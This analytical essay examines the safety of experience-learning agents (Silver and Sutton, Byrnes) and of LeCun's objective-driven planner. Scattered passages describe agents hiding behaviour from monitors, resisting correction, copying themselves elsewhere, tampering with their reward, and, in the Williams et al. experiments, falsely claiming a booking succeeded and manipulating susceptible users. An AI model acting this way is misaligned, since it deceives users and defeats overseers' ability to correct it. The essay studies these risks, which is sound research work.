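Silver and Sutton don't specify whether the agent knows that its reward will change, or over what period the upper level should maximise feedback. They also don't explain how the network first learns to interpret a request, a job that a language model might do. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog essay broadly sympathetic to their programme, asks which signal should dominate when two disagree, and how later evidence should revise what the agent learned earlier. A similar question arises when two people share a thermostat, since there is no single user whose satisfaction the agent could maximise.

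These omissions are understandable in a short chapter that presents the scheme as only one possible approach. But they make the scheme's safety hard to judge, because small design differences change the agent's incentives.

### The claimed safety benefits

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from experience will increase some safety risks and say further research is needed. They also claim three safety benefits.

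One advantage of an agent that keeps learning is that it can adapt. A fixed system may not detect that a piece of hardware has failed or that a pandemic has changed how people live, while a learning agent could respond to such changes. It could also recognise that its behaviour is causing people concern or distress and stop, instead of repeating the same mistake indefinitely.

However, an agent can notice distress without having a reason to relieve it. A pushy salesman, for example, notices a customer's discomfort and uses it to close the sale. *Experience Is More Than Reward* adds that the same awareness could help an agent recognise when people are monitoring it, learn which actions make them intervene, and hide behaviour they would reject.

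Silver and Sutton also claim that people can correct the reward before the damage becomes extreme. They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. They suggest that signs of human concern could modify the reward before paperclip production consumes all of the Earth's resources. People already adjust the goals they set for each other, as when a manager changes a sales target because her staff are gaming it. Silver and Sutton admit that, as with human goals, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

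The comparison with a manager is fair, but a manager has advantages that the user of a very capable agent may lack. She knows roughly what her staff can do, she can dismiss them, and most of them wouldn't commit fraud for a bonus even if she never checked.

Silver described a more ambitious version on Google DeepMind's podcast, in remarks that Byrnes quotes. He said that a system with the overall goal of supporting human well-being would understand people's signals of distress and happiness, and would choose a different combination of rewards as soon as its paperclips began to upset them. He did not want to claim to have the answers, and added, "We're not there yet". Nobody can measure well-being directly, so an engineer building this system would still have to choose a proxy measurement, which the agent could game like any other.

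According to Byrnes, Silver also agrees that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. His stated ambitions have grown, and in 2026 he said that Ineffable Intelligence aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", as The Decoder reported. Users would have to keep correcting such an agent for as long as it learns, even after it understands the world better than they do.

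### Does simulation remove the brake?

Silver and Sutton's remaining safety claim is that the time physical experiments take may naturally slow AI self-improvement. An agent that trains in a simulator can avoid much of this delay. AlphaProof practiced entirely on computers, and Silver and Sutton themselves suggest measuring a new material's strength in a simulator.

Silver's company is likely to rely on simulation too. Kahn reports that it wants to reach superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for game-playing AI, which learned from enormous numbers of simulated games. Its agreement with Google Cloud will give it Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc. These would let an agent gather experience in simulation far faster than it could in the physical world.

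The brake would still work in some fields. A simulator contains only what its builders know or have measured, so a simulated drug trial can't reveal a side effect that depends on unknown biology. But an AI that is improving its own learning algorithm mostly needs to run programs, so the length of a drug trial hardly affects it. The brake is therefore weakest for self-improvement, which Silver and Sutton hope it will slow.

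Slow consequences can also delay correction. If an agent recommends a diet that damages the user's kidneys over five years, she won't complain until years after the recommendation. A simulator could let engineers see a policy fail before anyone gets hurt, but they would have to simulate the user's reactions as well as the diet's effect on her kidneys.

### When every available reward is flawed

Byrnes's main objection to bi-level adjustment is that the upper level can only choose from the rewards available to it. In his example, a small learning system uses presses of a "good" button and a "bad" button to set coefficients on 100 real-world measurements, such as the user's body mass index, a company's profits or the number of Facebook likes. If a powerful agent would do something terrible under every combination of coefficients, a clever method of choosing among them won't help.

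Byrnes says Silver and Sutton may have a different design in mind. A neural network could compute a much richer reward than a list of coefficients, and it could respond to a user who says "stop". He argues that putting a learning algorithm inside the reward may change the form of specification gaming but won't eliminate it, and he offers to find the flaw in any design that its proponents write down in detail. This is a reasonable challenge, but it doesn't prove that every possible reward is bad. Byrnes thinks a good reward function probably exists, though he expects it to be very different from anything in the chapter.

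Another possible reply is that a reward can be useful for a month even if it would be disastrous for an agent to pursue it forever. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes this idea precise with a model in which a human cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy reward that includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the robot eventually has to reduce one attribute to increase another.

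Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the levels of these four attributes, and the squares of the levels can total at most 100. Suppose the designers reward only revenue and engagement, the robot raises these two equally while reducing the other two equally, and no level can fall below zero. With starting levels chosen for illustration, the result is as follows.

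| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy score rises throughout, while true utility rises at first and then falls below where it started. A designer who looked at the results early on would conclude, correctly at that point, that the reward was working.

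Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, a robot that keeps optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually reduce the human's utility below any given level. Pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. The result holds whatever optimisation algorithm the robot uses and whichever attributes the proxy includes.

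But the loss is avoidable if she can change the proxy along the way. At regular intervals she looks at the state of the world, then gives the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches it off. Each time, she should reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which for attribute i is

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here U is her utility, C measures the use of resources and sᵢ is the attribute's current level. Sensitivity is roughly the extra utility she gets from spending a little more of the resource on that attribute. In the example it equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement but only about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so she is right to reward the first two. When all four levels reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1, and she should stop the robot.

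This procedure guarantees improvement as long as the robot can't move the world too far between her visits. In rough terms,

speed of change × time between corrections < distance over which the current proxy remains reliable

If revenue and engagement each rise by half a point a week, she has eight weeks before the robot passes the point of highest utility. If the robot can make the whole change within a week, utility will already have fallen to 14.1 by her first visit. The risk from the fitness agent's 168 actions therefore depends on how much they can change in a week. Weekly scores may be enough for an agent that only schedules walks, but not for one that can also spend her savings.

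The result answers part of Byrnes's objection. Every fixed proxy in the model is bad in the long run, but a human can keep gaining by using several in sequence. Adjusting a reward can therefore achieve more than choosing a fixed one, as Silver and Sutton's argument requires.

But the guarantee has conditions. The robot must be efficient, meaning that it reduces other attributes only to increase the ones in its proxy. If it might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, the human can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off immediately, which gains her nothing. She must also see the true state of the world and know what she values most in it, which is much more information than a satisfaction score carries. Finally, the robot must not hinder her from changing the proxy, a condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call key. In their model, the robot never tries to hinder or mislead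 her.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* lists their paper among works on limiting an agent's optimisation power, and the condition on speed is one such limit. A more capable agent will tend to violate this condition because it can change more of the world between one Sunday and the next.

### An agent that influences its feedback

A real user knows the state of the world partly through what her agent tells her. This gives the agent ways to raise its reward without improving anything, and researchers call the more direct ones reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs. A fitness agent tampers with the reward function if it rewrites the network's weights, and with the inputs if it puts the tracker on a paint shaker.

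They argue that suitable design can remove an agent's reason to do either. To prevent tampering with the function, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, recommends "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function. The agent judges a whole plan by its current reward function, including the part that comes after any change to the function, so it gains nothing by switching to an easier one. In the same way, most parents would refuse a pill that made them happy to neglect their children, because they judge the pill by the values they have before taking it.

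Bi-level adjustment relies on the user changing the reward function, but an agent that judges next month by today's reward has a reason to prevent her from changing it on Sunday. A designer could remove this reason by making the agent plan as though today's reward will stay in force, so that it neither seeks nor resists a change. However, this safeguard affects only the agent's planning. In the weekly example, the upper level selects weights that reward flattery because flattery earned an 8, and this can happen even if the agent never plans to influence the score.

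Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make a more pessimistic argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Suppose a user types 9 into an app whenever she is pleased with her fitness, and the agent has to work out whether it is being rewarded for her fitness or for the appearance of a 9 in the app. Both explanations fit everything the agent has seen. If it enters a 9 itself and receives the reward, it has evidence against the fitness explanation. No observation can refute the other explanation, because a reward follows every 9. The agent therefore has an incentive to take control of the app and keep entering 9s.

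In an essay for The Decoder, Cohen and colleagues conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival. They say their argument relies on a few assumptions, and it concerns an advanced agent that learns its goal from rewards and plans in an unfamiliar environment. An agent shaped by reinforcement learning may not reason this way. Byrnes points out that many people avoid addictive drugs even though the brain's reward system would respond strongly to them. They reject the plan of taking the drug because they judge it by what they have already learned to value. An agent with a learned value function might reject tampering for the same reason, provided it had learned to value something better.

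Experiments show that feedback can corrupt agents much less advanced than those Cohen and colleagues have in mind. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chat model. They let it talk to simulated users, collected the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, trained it on those ratings and repeated the process. The conversations covered 28 kinds of situation in four settings and began from 128,000 different prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users and gave their ratings, except in one setting where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings.

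In the therapy setting, users expressed a strong desire to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated the chatbot well for supporting them, so it learned to encourage them. In the booking setting, the booking tool failed without users seeing it, and the chatbot learned to claim that it had booked the ticket. When users asked for advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the bad consequences, which made users much more likely to go ahead. It also learned to agree with political opinions, however extreme. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training and worsened with more training.

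Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy users so that most would not reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent would, the model learned to identify them from the conversation and behaved properly with everyone else. The weekly scores from earlier show why, if we suppose that 2 per cent of users would give flattery an 8 while the rest would see through it and give it a 4.

| Behaviour | Score from 98% of users | Score from 2% of users | Average |
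|---|---|---|---|
| Good service for everyone | 7 | 7 | 7.00 |
| Flattery for everyone | 4 | 8 | 4.08 |
| Flattery only for those it works on | 7 | 8 | 7.02 |

Targeted flattery has the highest average, but only by 0.02, so a developer watching the average would hardly notice it. Standard tests don't detect the real equivalent either. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, Williams and colleagues found no difference between the trained model and the original on tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

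They also tried to prevent the problem by changing the training data. Adding safety examples, even as 75 per cent of the data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the chatbot lying about the ticket, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

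Williams and colleagues simulated all the users and built in the weaknesses that the model learned to exploit. They call the advice setting unrealistic, because harmful choices in it always led to a good experience. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. But the researchers found similar behaviour in a second family of models with up to 27 billion parameters, and the 2 per cent result means that the concern holds even if most of the simulated users are unrealistic.

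Silver and Sutton could reply that much of this feedback wasn't grounded. A passenger who rates the chatbot after being turned away at the airport won't give it a thumbs up. This reply works well against the lie about the ticket, which Williams and colleagues agree users would probably discover. It works less well against the remark about New York weather, because a passenger who never travels doesn't find out that the booking tool failed.

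The agents in Silver and Sutton's proposal would also know their users far better than a model knows its paid raters. Raters are usually anonymous to the model, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. An agent that has spent a year with one person could learn which tricks work on that person.

### Correcting an agent that expects correction

Engineers already correct rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, see what it does, and if they don't like it, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. In the boat-racing game, they could add waypoints along the course so that going in circles no longer earned a high score. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and agrees that it works well now. He expects it to keep working on dishonesty in reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, because developers can penalise flagrant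 lying as they penalise wrong answers.

He predicts that the loop will eventually fail catastrophically. An agent that plans well enough will treat its own correction as another obstacle. If it thinks its programmers may change its goal, it can prepare for that, just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch. It might behave well while they are watching and meanwhile copy itself to another computer. Until then, developers would see increasingly impressive and profitable agents, and they could infer little from that success about whether the problem was coming.

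Learning from mistakes doesn't help much here. The agent chooses between plans using its value function, and the reward can correct a misjudgement only after the agent has acted. That is soon enough if the mistake is an unwelcome late-night walk, but if the plan is to escape or to edit the reward function, there may be no chance to correct it afterwards. Byrnes compares such editing to an alcoholic taking disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, so that his future rewards fit what he values now. The alcoholic is acting wisely, but an agent that protected a bad goal this way would be very hard to correct.

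Early correction may teach an agent to cooperate before it is strong enough to resist its users successfully, because a weak agent's attempts to resist will be clumsy and get a low score. But the agent may learn only that resistance fails while it is weak, and resist once it can succeed. Similarly, a chess program learns early in training that losing its queen is bad, but a strong program still sacrifices its queen when it calculates that this wins the game. Designers could try to give the agent a reason to accept correction that doesn't depend on being weak, perhaps by making it uncertain about what its reward should be.

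Clumsy attempts at resistance would at least warn developers. Byrnes fears that developers would train away the visible signs, congratulate themselves and carry on. The booking chatbot is a small example of how this could happen. When training removed the lies that a checking model could recognise, the chatbot learned another way to avoid bad ratings, which the checker was more likely to miss. It did this without planning to avoid correction or having a goal to protect.

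## Planning against costs and guardrails

Silver and Sutton would let a user's reactions change the reward while the agent works. LeCun would instead fix part of the objective before the agent starts, so that neither learning nor outsiders could change it. His agent uses the objective each time it plans an action.

### The six modules

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) divides an agent into six modules. Suppose they control a hospital robot that carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward.

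The perception module uses camera images and other sensor readings to estimate the current state of the world, including where the robot is, where the walls are, and whether somebody is standing in the corridor. A neural network has learned to produce this estimate as a set of numbers. Nobody has labelled the numbers, and they leave out most of what the camera records.

Besides predicting the results of actions, the world model fills in what perception missed, such as what lies behind a half-open door. Because several futures are usually possible, it also takes latent variables, extra inputs that represent information unavailable to the robot. One might represent whether the man in the corridor is about to step backwards. Different values give different predictions.

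The cost module turns any state, present or predicted, into a single number that LeCun calls energy and compares to discomfort. It has two parts, a fixed intrinsic cost that scores the state it is given and a critic that learns to estimate future intrinsic cost.

A short-term memory stores states along with their costs, and the critic trains on these records. The actor proposes sequences of actions and improves them. The configurator prepares the other modules for the current task. For a delivery, it might direct perception to door numbers and set the cost to fall as the robot nears the ward. LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a complex task into subgoals.

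All the modules are meant to be differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in any action would change the total cost. It can then adjust a whole sequence of actions to lower the cost, which is usually much faster than trying sequences without this information.

### One planning cycle

The robot is at the pharmacy door and has to get past the man in the corridor. It goes through these steps:

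1. Perception estimates the current state, s₀.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, perhaps straight down the middle of the corridor.
3. The world model predicts the state after each action in turn: s₁ from s₀ and a₀, then s₂ from s₁ and a₁, up to a final state s_T.
4. The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the actions to lower the total. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until it stops finding improvements.
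6. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few.
7. The memory stores the states and costs, and the cycle begins again with a new look at the corridor.

Control engineers have used this procedure, called model-predictive control, for decades. LeCun says his version differs from the classical one in that the agent learns its world model and cost function. Because the agent plans again after every action, it can adjust to surprises. If the man unexpectedly steps backwards, the next plan starts from his new position. Replanning doesn't help, however, if the first action has already caused the harm.

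A long task needs plans at several levels of detail. LeCun's Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) gives the example of travelling from his New York office to Paris. The top level plans to reach the airport and catch a plane. Distance from the airport then becomes the cost for the level below, which plans to go down to the street and take a taxi. He puts guardrails at every level.

The agent doesn't always plan, however. Planning is slow, and in LeCun's design the agent can plan only one task at a time because it has only one world model. The agent therefore trains a second network, a policy, to copy the actions that planning produced. The policy can then choose actions directly from the current state, without using the world model or the cost module. LeCun calls this Mode-1, and planning Mode-2.

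### The cost formulas

In the 2022 paper, the cost of a state s is the sum of the two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + u_k IC_k(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + v_l TC_l(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, and TC ("trainable cost") is the critic. Each is a weighted sum of simpler terms, and the configurator sets the weights u and v.

The intrinsic terms are the agent's basic drives. LeCun suggests some that resemble pain and hunger, such as a cost for overloaded joints or a low battery. Others would drive a legged robot to stand up or make an agent curious. He also suggests social drives that would make the agent seek human company, enjoy praise and find people's pain unpleasant. Meta AI adds a term for violations of hard-coded rules of behaviour.

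The critic learns to predict the intrinsic cost. In the simplest version, the agent takes a state from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost it recorded some time δ later, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error

( IC(s at time τ + δ) − TC(s at time τ) )²

If the robot's battery tends to run low ten minutes after it passes the last charging point, the critic learns to assign a higher cost to passing that point with a half-empty battery. The planner can then avoid the problem without predicting ten minutes ahead. But the critic's estimates are learned, and like those of any value function, they can be wrong about situations that differ from those in memory.

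In his later talks, LeCun draws the objective differently, with a task cost on the final state and guardrail costs on every predicted state along the way. Written out as a formula, with weights added as in the 2022 version, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

C_task(s_T) + Σₜ Σₖ wₖ Gₖ(sₜ)

C_task measures how far the final state is from the goal. Each Gₖ is a guardrail cost, wₖ is its weight, and the sums run over all guardrails and predicted states. The guardrails have to cover the whole route because a robot could knock somebody over on its way to the ward and still end up in the right place. LeCun (2026) uses the same arrangement in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University.

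A guardrail can only apply to the states that the world model predicts. If the model predicts one state per second and a robot moves at two metres a second, the robot could brush past somebody between two predicted states. At the level where the agent plans to "get to the airport", successive states may be an hour apart, so a guardrail there can't replace guardrails at lower levels.

This design can still use human examples. LeCun lists four ways to specify an agent's behaviour, and two of them use expert teachers. The agent can copy what the expert does, or it can infer a cost that the expert seems to be minimising and use it as part of the critic. He prefers to write the objective directly, because an agent with an objective can adapt when conditions change.

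### What is fixed, and what the configurator may change

LeCun makes the intrinsic cost immutable to prevent behavioural collapse or "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". If training could alter the intrinsic cost, the quickest way for the system to reduce its discomfort would be to learn not to feel any, and it would then have no reason to do anything useful. The fixed cost also gives the critic a stable target. LeCun rules out external modification as well, so a user can't persuade the agent to drop its inhibitions, the way jailbreakers regularly do with chatbots.

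If the cost module is immutable, any mistakes in it stay until an engineer replaces the module. The hospital could not rely on patients' complaints to correct a badly written guardrail, as it might under bi-level adjustment. LeCun seems to answer this problem with testing. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) proposes to solve the alignment problem "through trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems". His approach is therefore more like Byrnes's usual agent debugging loop than the word "immutable" suggests, and it has the same weakness if an agent behaves differently outside the sandbox.

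Fixing the cost terms doesn't fix the agent's behaviour, because the configurator can still change their weights. If it sets a guardrail's weight to zero, the guardrail has no effect, even though its term is unchanged. LeCun recognises part of this problem and suggests limiting the configurator to simple weight changes in the intrinsic cost, since more complex changes could make the basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". The critic, which handles subgoals, could be much more flexible. In his 2023 and 2024 talks, LeCun calls the guardrails "immutable objective terms", but he doesn't say whether their weights are immutable too.

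Even a minimum weight for each guardrail would not be enough, because the robot's choice depends on the guardrail's weight relative to the task's. Multiplying the task cost by four for an urgent delivery has the same effect on that choice as dividing the guardrail's weight by four. A designer would need to limit both the task's weight and the guardrail's, or enforce the guardrail outside the sum.

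The guardrail's inputs can change as well. A fixed formula that adds cost when a person is near relies on the numbers that perception uses to represent people. If perception keeps learning, those numbers may come to represent something else, and the formula would then measure the wrong thing. The designers could freeze perception too, but then the robot could not learn to recognise a new kind of wheelchair.

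### Penalties and hard limits

Return to the robot and the man in the corridor. The robot can pass close to him or take a detour through the next corridor. Let the total cost be

total = task + weight × guardrail

Passing close has a task cost of 1 because it is quick, and a guardrail cost of 4. The detour has a task cost of 3 and a guardrail cost of 0.

| Guardrail | Passing close | Detour | What the robot does |
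|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.25 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 | Passes close |
| Weight 0.5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 | Either |
| Weight 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 | Takes the detour |
| Hard limit: no guardrail cost allowed | Ruled out | 3 | Takes the detour |
| Any weight or the hard limit, with the man mistaken for furniture | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 | Passes close |

With a penalty, a large enough saving in task cost can outweigh the guardrail. Weight 1 is enough here, but if building work blocked the detour and raised its task cost to 6, the robot would pass close again. A hard limit removes this trade-off, because the planner may consider only plans whose predicted guardrail cost stays within the limit, however much longer they take.

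LeCun's descriptions fit both penalties and hard limits. His diagrams show guardrail costs that the agent minimises together with the task cost, which makes them penalties. But his 2026 slides say the agent accomplishes its task "subject to safety guardrails", and in mathematics "subject to" normally introduces a hard limit. The difference matters a lot for claims of safety by design, because with a penalty someone still has to decide how many minutes of delay to accept to avoid a near miss.

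Hard limits can leave a planner with no acceptable plan, as when both corridors are full of people at visiting time. A planner with penalties would still choose the least bad route, but one with hard limits needs a fallback. Stopping is sensible for most hospital robots, but stopping a car on a motorway creates a new danger. The designer also has to choose the limit carefully, because a robot that may never come within a metre of anyone will spend most of the day waiting at the pharmacy.

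A method from optimal control connects the two versions. LeCun describes planning as a Lagrangian optimisation problem, which means giving each constraint a weight and adjusting the weights until the solution satisfies every constraint. In the classical work he cites, the constraints are the laws of motion, which require each state to follow from the one before it. Engineers can treat a safety limit the same way, raising the guardrail's weight until the planned route respects the limit. In the example, this happens at a weight just above 0.5. The designer then only has to state what is allowed, without guessing the right weight.

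None of this helps if the robot's perception system mistakes the man for furniture. The predicted guardrail cost is then zero, so the planner chooses the shorter route whatever weight that cost has, and the route also satisfies the hard limit. The robot may recognise him as it gets closer and plan again, but that only helps if it still has room to stop.

### Average cost and worst case

So far the guardrail cost of passing close has been exactly 4. Suppose now that 4 is the average cost. There is a 5 per cent chance that the man steps back into the robot, which would cost 80, and otherwise there is no cost (0.05 × 80 = 4).

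LeCun suggests that the agent could try many values of the latent variables and choose the actions with the lowest average cost, or the lowest combination of average and variance, to reduce risk. In games and other contests, he suggests that it should look for the values that make the cost highest. In his Harvard lecture, he says more generally that the agent can plan for the average case or the worst case. With the guardrail's weight at 0.25, the robot's action depends on which method it uses.

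| How the planner scores a route | Passing close | Detour | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2 | 3 | Passes close |
| Average cost plus a tenth of its variance | 2 + 1.9 = 3.9 | 3 | Takes the detour |
| Worst case | 1 + 0.25 × 80 = 21 | 3 | Takes the detour |

Planning for the worst case is sometimes the right choice for safety. Meta AI describes a driver who slows down at a junction in case another driver runs a stop sign, even though the other driver will probably stop.

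But worst-case planning can lead to reckless choices because it ignores probability. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that somebody walks out of a side room during the detour and the robot hits them, at the same cost as a collision when passing close. The worst case on either route is now a collision, but the detour's total cost is higher because the route itself costs 3 rather than 1. The robot therefore passes close, although a collision is 500 times as likely that way. In a hospital, nearly every route has some remote chance of a collision, so the designer needs a rule that accounts for probability. One option is to rule out any route with more than, say, a 1 per cent chance of a collision and then choose the remaining route with the lowest average cost.

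The planner also has to find the bad outcome before it can allow for it. If it samples 20 possible futures for the man in the corridor, it will miss the 5 per cent outcome about 36 per cent of the time, and both methods will then treat passing close as perfectly safe. With 100 samples, it will miss the outcome less than 1 per cent of the time. Checking every possible future soon becomes impossible because, as LeCun points out, a latent variable that can take k values at each step gives kᵗ possible futures after t steps. With only two values and 20 steps, that is more than a million for each plan, so the agent has to decide which futures to leave out.

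### "By design, not by fine-tuning"

In Language Log's transcript, LeCun's contrast is with language models, which depend on fine-tuning. His case against them has three parts.

The first concerns coverage. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview in the journal *Dædalus*, LeCun says that developers fine-tune models on common questions, but the number of possible questions is infinite and training always misses a long tail of them. A planner can handle a new situation by working out what would happen in it. This is an advantage, but the training of the planner's world model and perception also misses a long tail of situations, which might include a patient crawling along the floor.

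The second is about errors that accumulate. If each token that a language model produces has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, LeCun argues, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1 per cent chance of error, an answer of 100 tokens would be correct about 37 per cent of the time, and one of 500 tokens less than 1 per cent. LeCun concluded in 2023 that this could not be fixed without a major redesign. But this calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from them. Developers have since trained models to check their work and go back when they find a mistake. The argument would also apply to LeCun's planner, which feeds each predicted state back into the world model to predict the next. If each prediction had a 1 per cent chance of going badly wrong, a plan of 100 steps would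 be sound about 37 per cent of the time. The planner recovers by observing the result of each action and planning again, much as a language model does when it runs its code and reads the error message.

His third argument is that language models act without foresight. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him as saying that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without such a prediction might be dangerous. This criticism applies more to a bare next-word predictor than to current agents, many of which reason at length about what a command will do before running it. In the interview with Manyika, LeCun acknowledges that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them, but he calls this a very primitive form of search and says that such systems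 are no longer pure language models. The remaining difference is that his agent could not plan without predicting consequences, whereas a language model can skip this step.

The design's clearest advantage is that people can change the agent's goal without retraining it. The world model describes how the hospital works, not what the robot should do there, so the robot can use the same model to deliver medicine or collect laundry. A new speed limit near the children's ward could take effect at the next planning cycle. A developer can also give a language model new written instructions without retraining it, but the model might not follow them. The planner chooses actions based only on their costs, so it will follow the new limit as far as its predictions allow.

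LeCun's guardrails also apply while the agent is running, because the planner checks each plan against them before acting. Fine-tuning changes a language model's tendencies but doesn't check its individual outputs. Developers can get some of this protection by running a separate filter over the model's output, but the filter usually checks only the text, while LeCun's guardrails would check the plan's predicted consequences.

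The agent loses this advantage whenever it acts from habit. A Mode-1 policy has learned to copy plans that respected the guardrails, so it will probably behave well in familiar situations, but nothing checks its actions against the guardrails first. Its good behavior is a trained tendency, which is what LeCun dislikes about fine-tuning, and it could fail in the same long tail of unusual situations. If the engineers changed the speed limit near the children's ward, the policy would keep driving at the old speed until it had learned from new plans. They could have the world model and guardrails check each habitual action first, but the agent would then lose some of the speed that made habits worthwhile.

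LeCun's plan for chatbots could bring back some of the problems of fine-tuning. In his MIT talk, a chatbot first plans an abstract representation of its answer, using costs for things like factuality and toxicity, and a language model then turns that representation into words. He says that this needs no RLHF, and that "costs minimization gives guarantees". But nobody knows how to write an explicit formula for toxicity. The toxicity cost would most likely be a network trained on examples people have labelled as toxic or harmless, which brings back human raters and a learned score that an optimiser can exploit. Making the network immutable would preserve its errors. And since the guardrails apply to the abstract plan, the language model might still turn a harmless plan into an offensive sentence.

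Minimisation guarantees at most that no other plan has a lower predicted cost. It doesn't always guarantee even that, because a gradual search can stop at a plan that no small change would improve, although a very different plan would have a lower predicted cost.

### Reading a plan before it happens

Ivan Vendrov wrote *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* soon after the 2022 paper appeared. The essay assumes, for the sake of argument, that the first AI systems to transform the world will use this architecture.

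Vendrov's most hopeful conclusion is that interpretability, the work of finding out what a neural network is doing and why, would become much easier. A policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning goes straight from observation to action, so an engineer has to guess its purpose from millions of internal numbers. LeCun's agent makes an explicit plan, so an engineer could inspect the states it predicts and block the plan if any were catastrophic, even if no guardrail covered the danger. If the hospital robot's plan would leave a fire door wedged open, for example, she could see this and stop the robot.

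His argument has two conditions. First, engineers must be able to work out what the world model's internal numbers mean, which Vendrov thinks they could do by studying the network's components one at a time. Second, each module must perform only its own function. If developers train the whole system together, the world model or the configurator might learn policies of its own, so part of the decision would be made outside the plan. For example, a world model might learn to predict slightly worse outcomes for routes that the system had done badly on before, whether or not those outcomes would occur. Engineers could still read the plan, but it would no longer fully explain the robot's choice.

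Some readers who commented on Vendrov's essay doubted that the advantage was so large. One objected that the system would still consist of learned numbers and be no easier to interpret than any other neural network. Another thought this design would be extraordinarily hard to interpret, and other designs even harder. Vendrov answered that every action at least has a clear causal explanation: the agent took it because it predicted a particular low-cost state. He thought decoding that state might be hard, but much easier than decoding a policy network's goal.

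This seems right as a comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison with current language models is less one-sided. These models often write out their reasoning in readable English, but what they write may not be the real cause of what they do. LeCun's agent would act on its actual plan, but the plan would be in a code that engineers would have to learn to translate. They would probably train a second network to turn the predicted states into pictures or descriptions, and that network would be least reliable for unusual states, where inspection matters most. Some of the unpredictable details that the world model discards may also matter to people. If the predicted state doesn't include the expression on a patient's face, neither an engineer nor a guardrail can detect from the plan that the robot will frighten her.

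Vendrov expects most of the design's safety properties to emerge from the interaction between a powerful world model and some simple drives, which makes them hard to predict in advance. In the discussion he called such agents "definitely dangerous by default". He compares the work ahead to making self-driving cars safe, where engineers understand each component but still need enormous amounts of testing. Much would also depend on the organisations that deploy the agents, including how much power they give them, how far ahead they let them plan and how thoroughly they check the plans. He cites a rule of thumb from computer engineering that each additional nine of reliability costs ten times as much. On that rule, going from 99 per cent to 99.999 per cent would multiply the cost by a thousand, and a company in a hurry might settle for less reliability.

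### When the predictions or the costs are wrong

An agent that searches for the plan with the best predicted score is, in effect, also searching for mistakes in its predictions. Suppose a robot considers 1,000 shortcuts that would all end in a collision, and its guardrail misses one in 200 of them. About five of the shortcuts will look both quick and safe, and the planner will choose one of them over a slower route that is safe. A more thorough search makes this worse because it finds more of the errors. The same guardrail would look excellent in a test on randomly chosen plans, where it would catch 99.5 per cent of collisions.

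In 2023, LeCun's list of unsolved problems included "planning with inaccurate world models" and preventing bad plans in parts of the world where the model is uncertain. In the interview with Manyika, he says that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are. A planner could then add a cost for uncertainty and keep to situations the model knows well.

However, he wants the agent to use the same ability for curiosity. When it is unsure what an action will do, he says, it should take the action, observe the result and correct its model, as babies do when they drop toys from a high chair to see whether they fall. An uncertainty cost would discourage these experiments. The agent can do both if it experiments where mistakes do little harm, in a simulator or an empty corridor, and avoids uncertainty elsewhere. But it would have to know beforehand which mistakes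 would do little harm.

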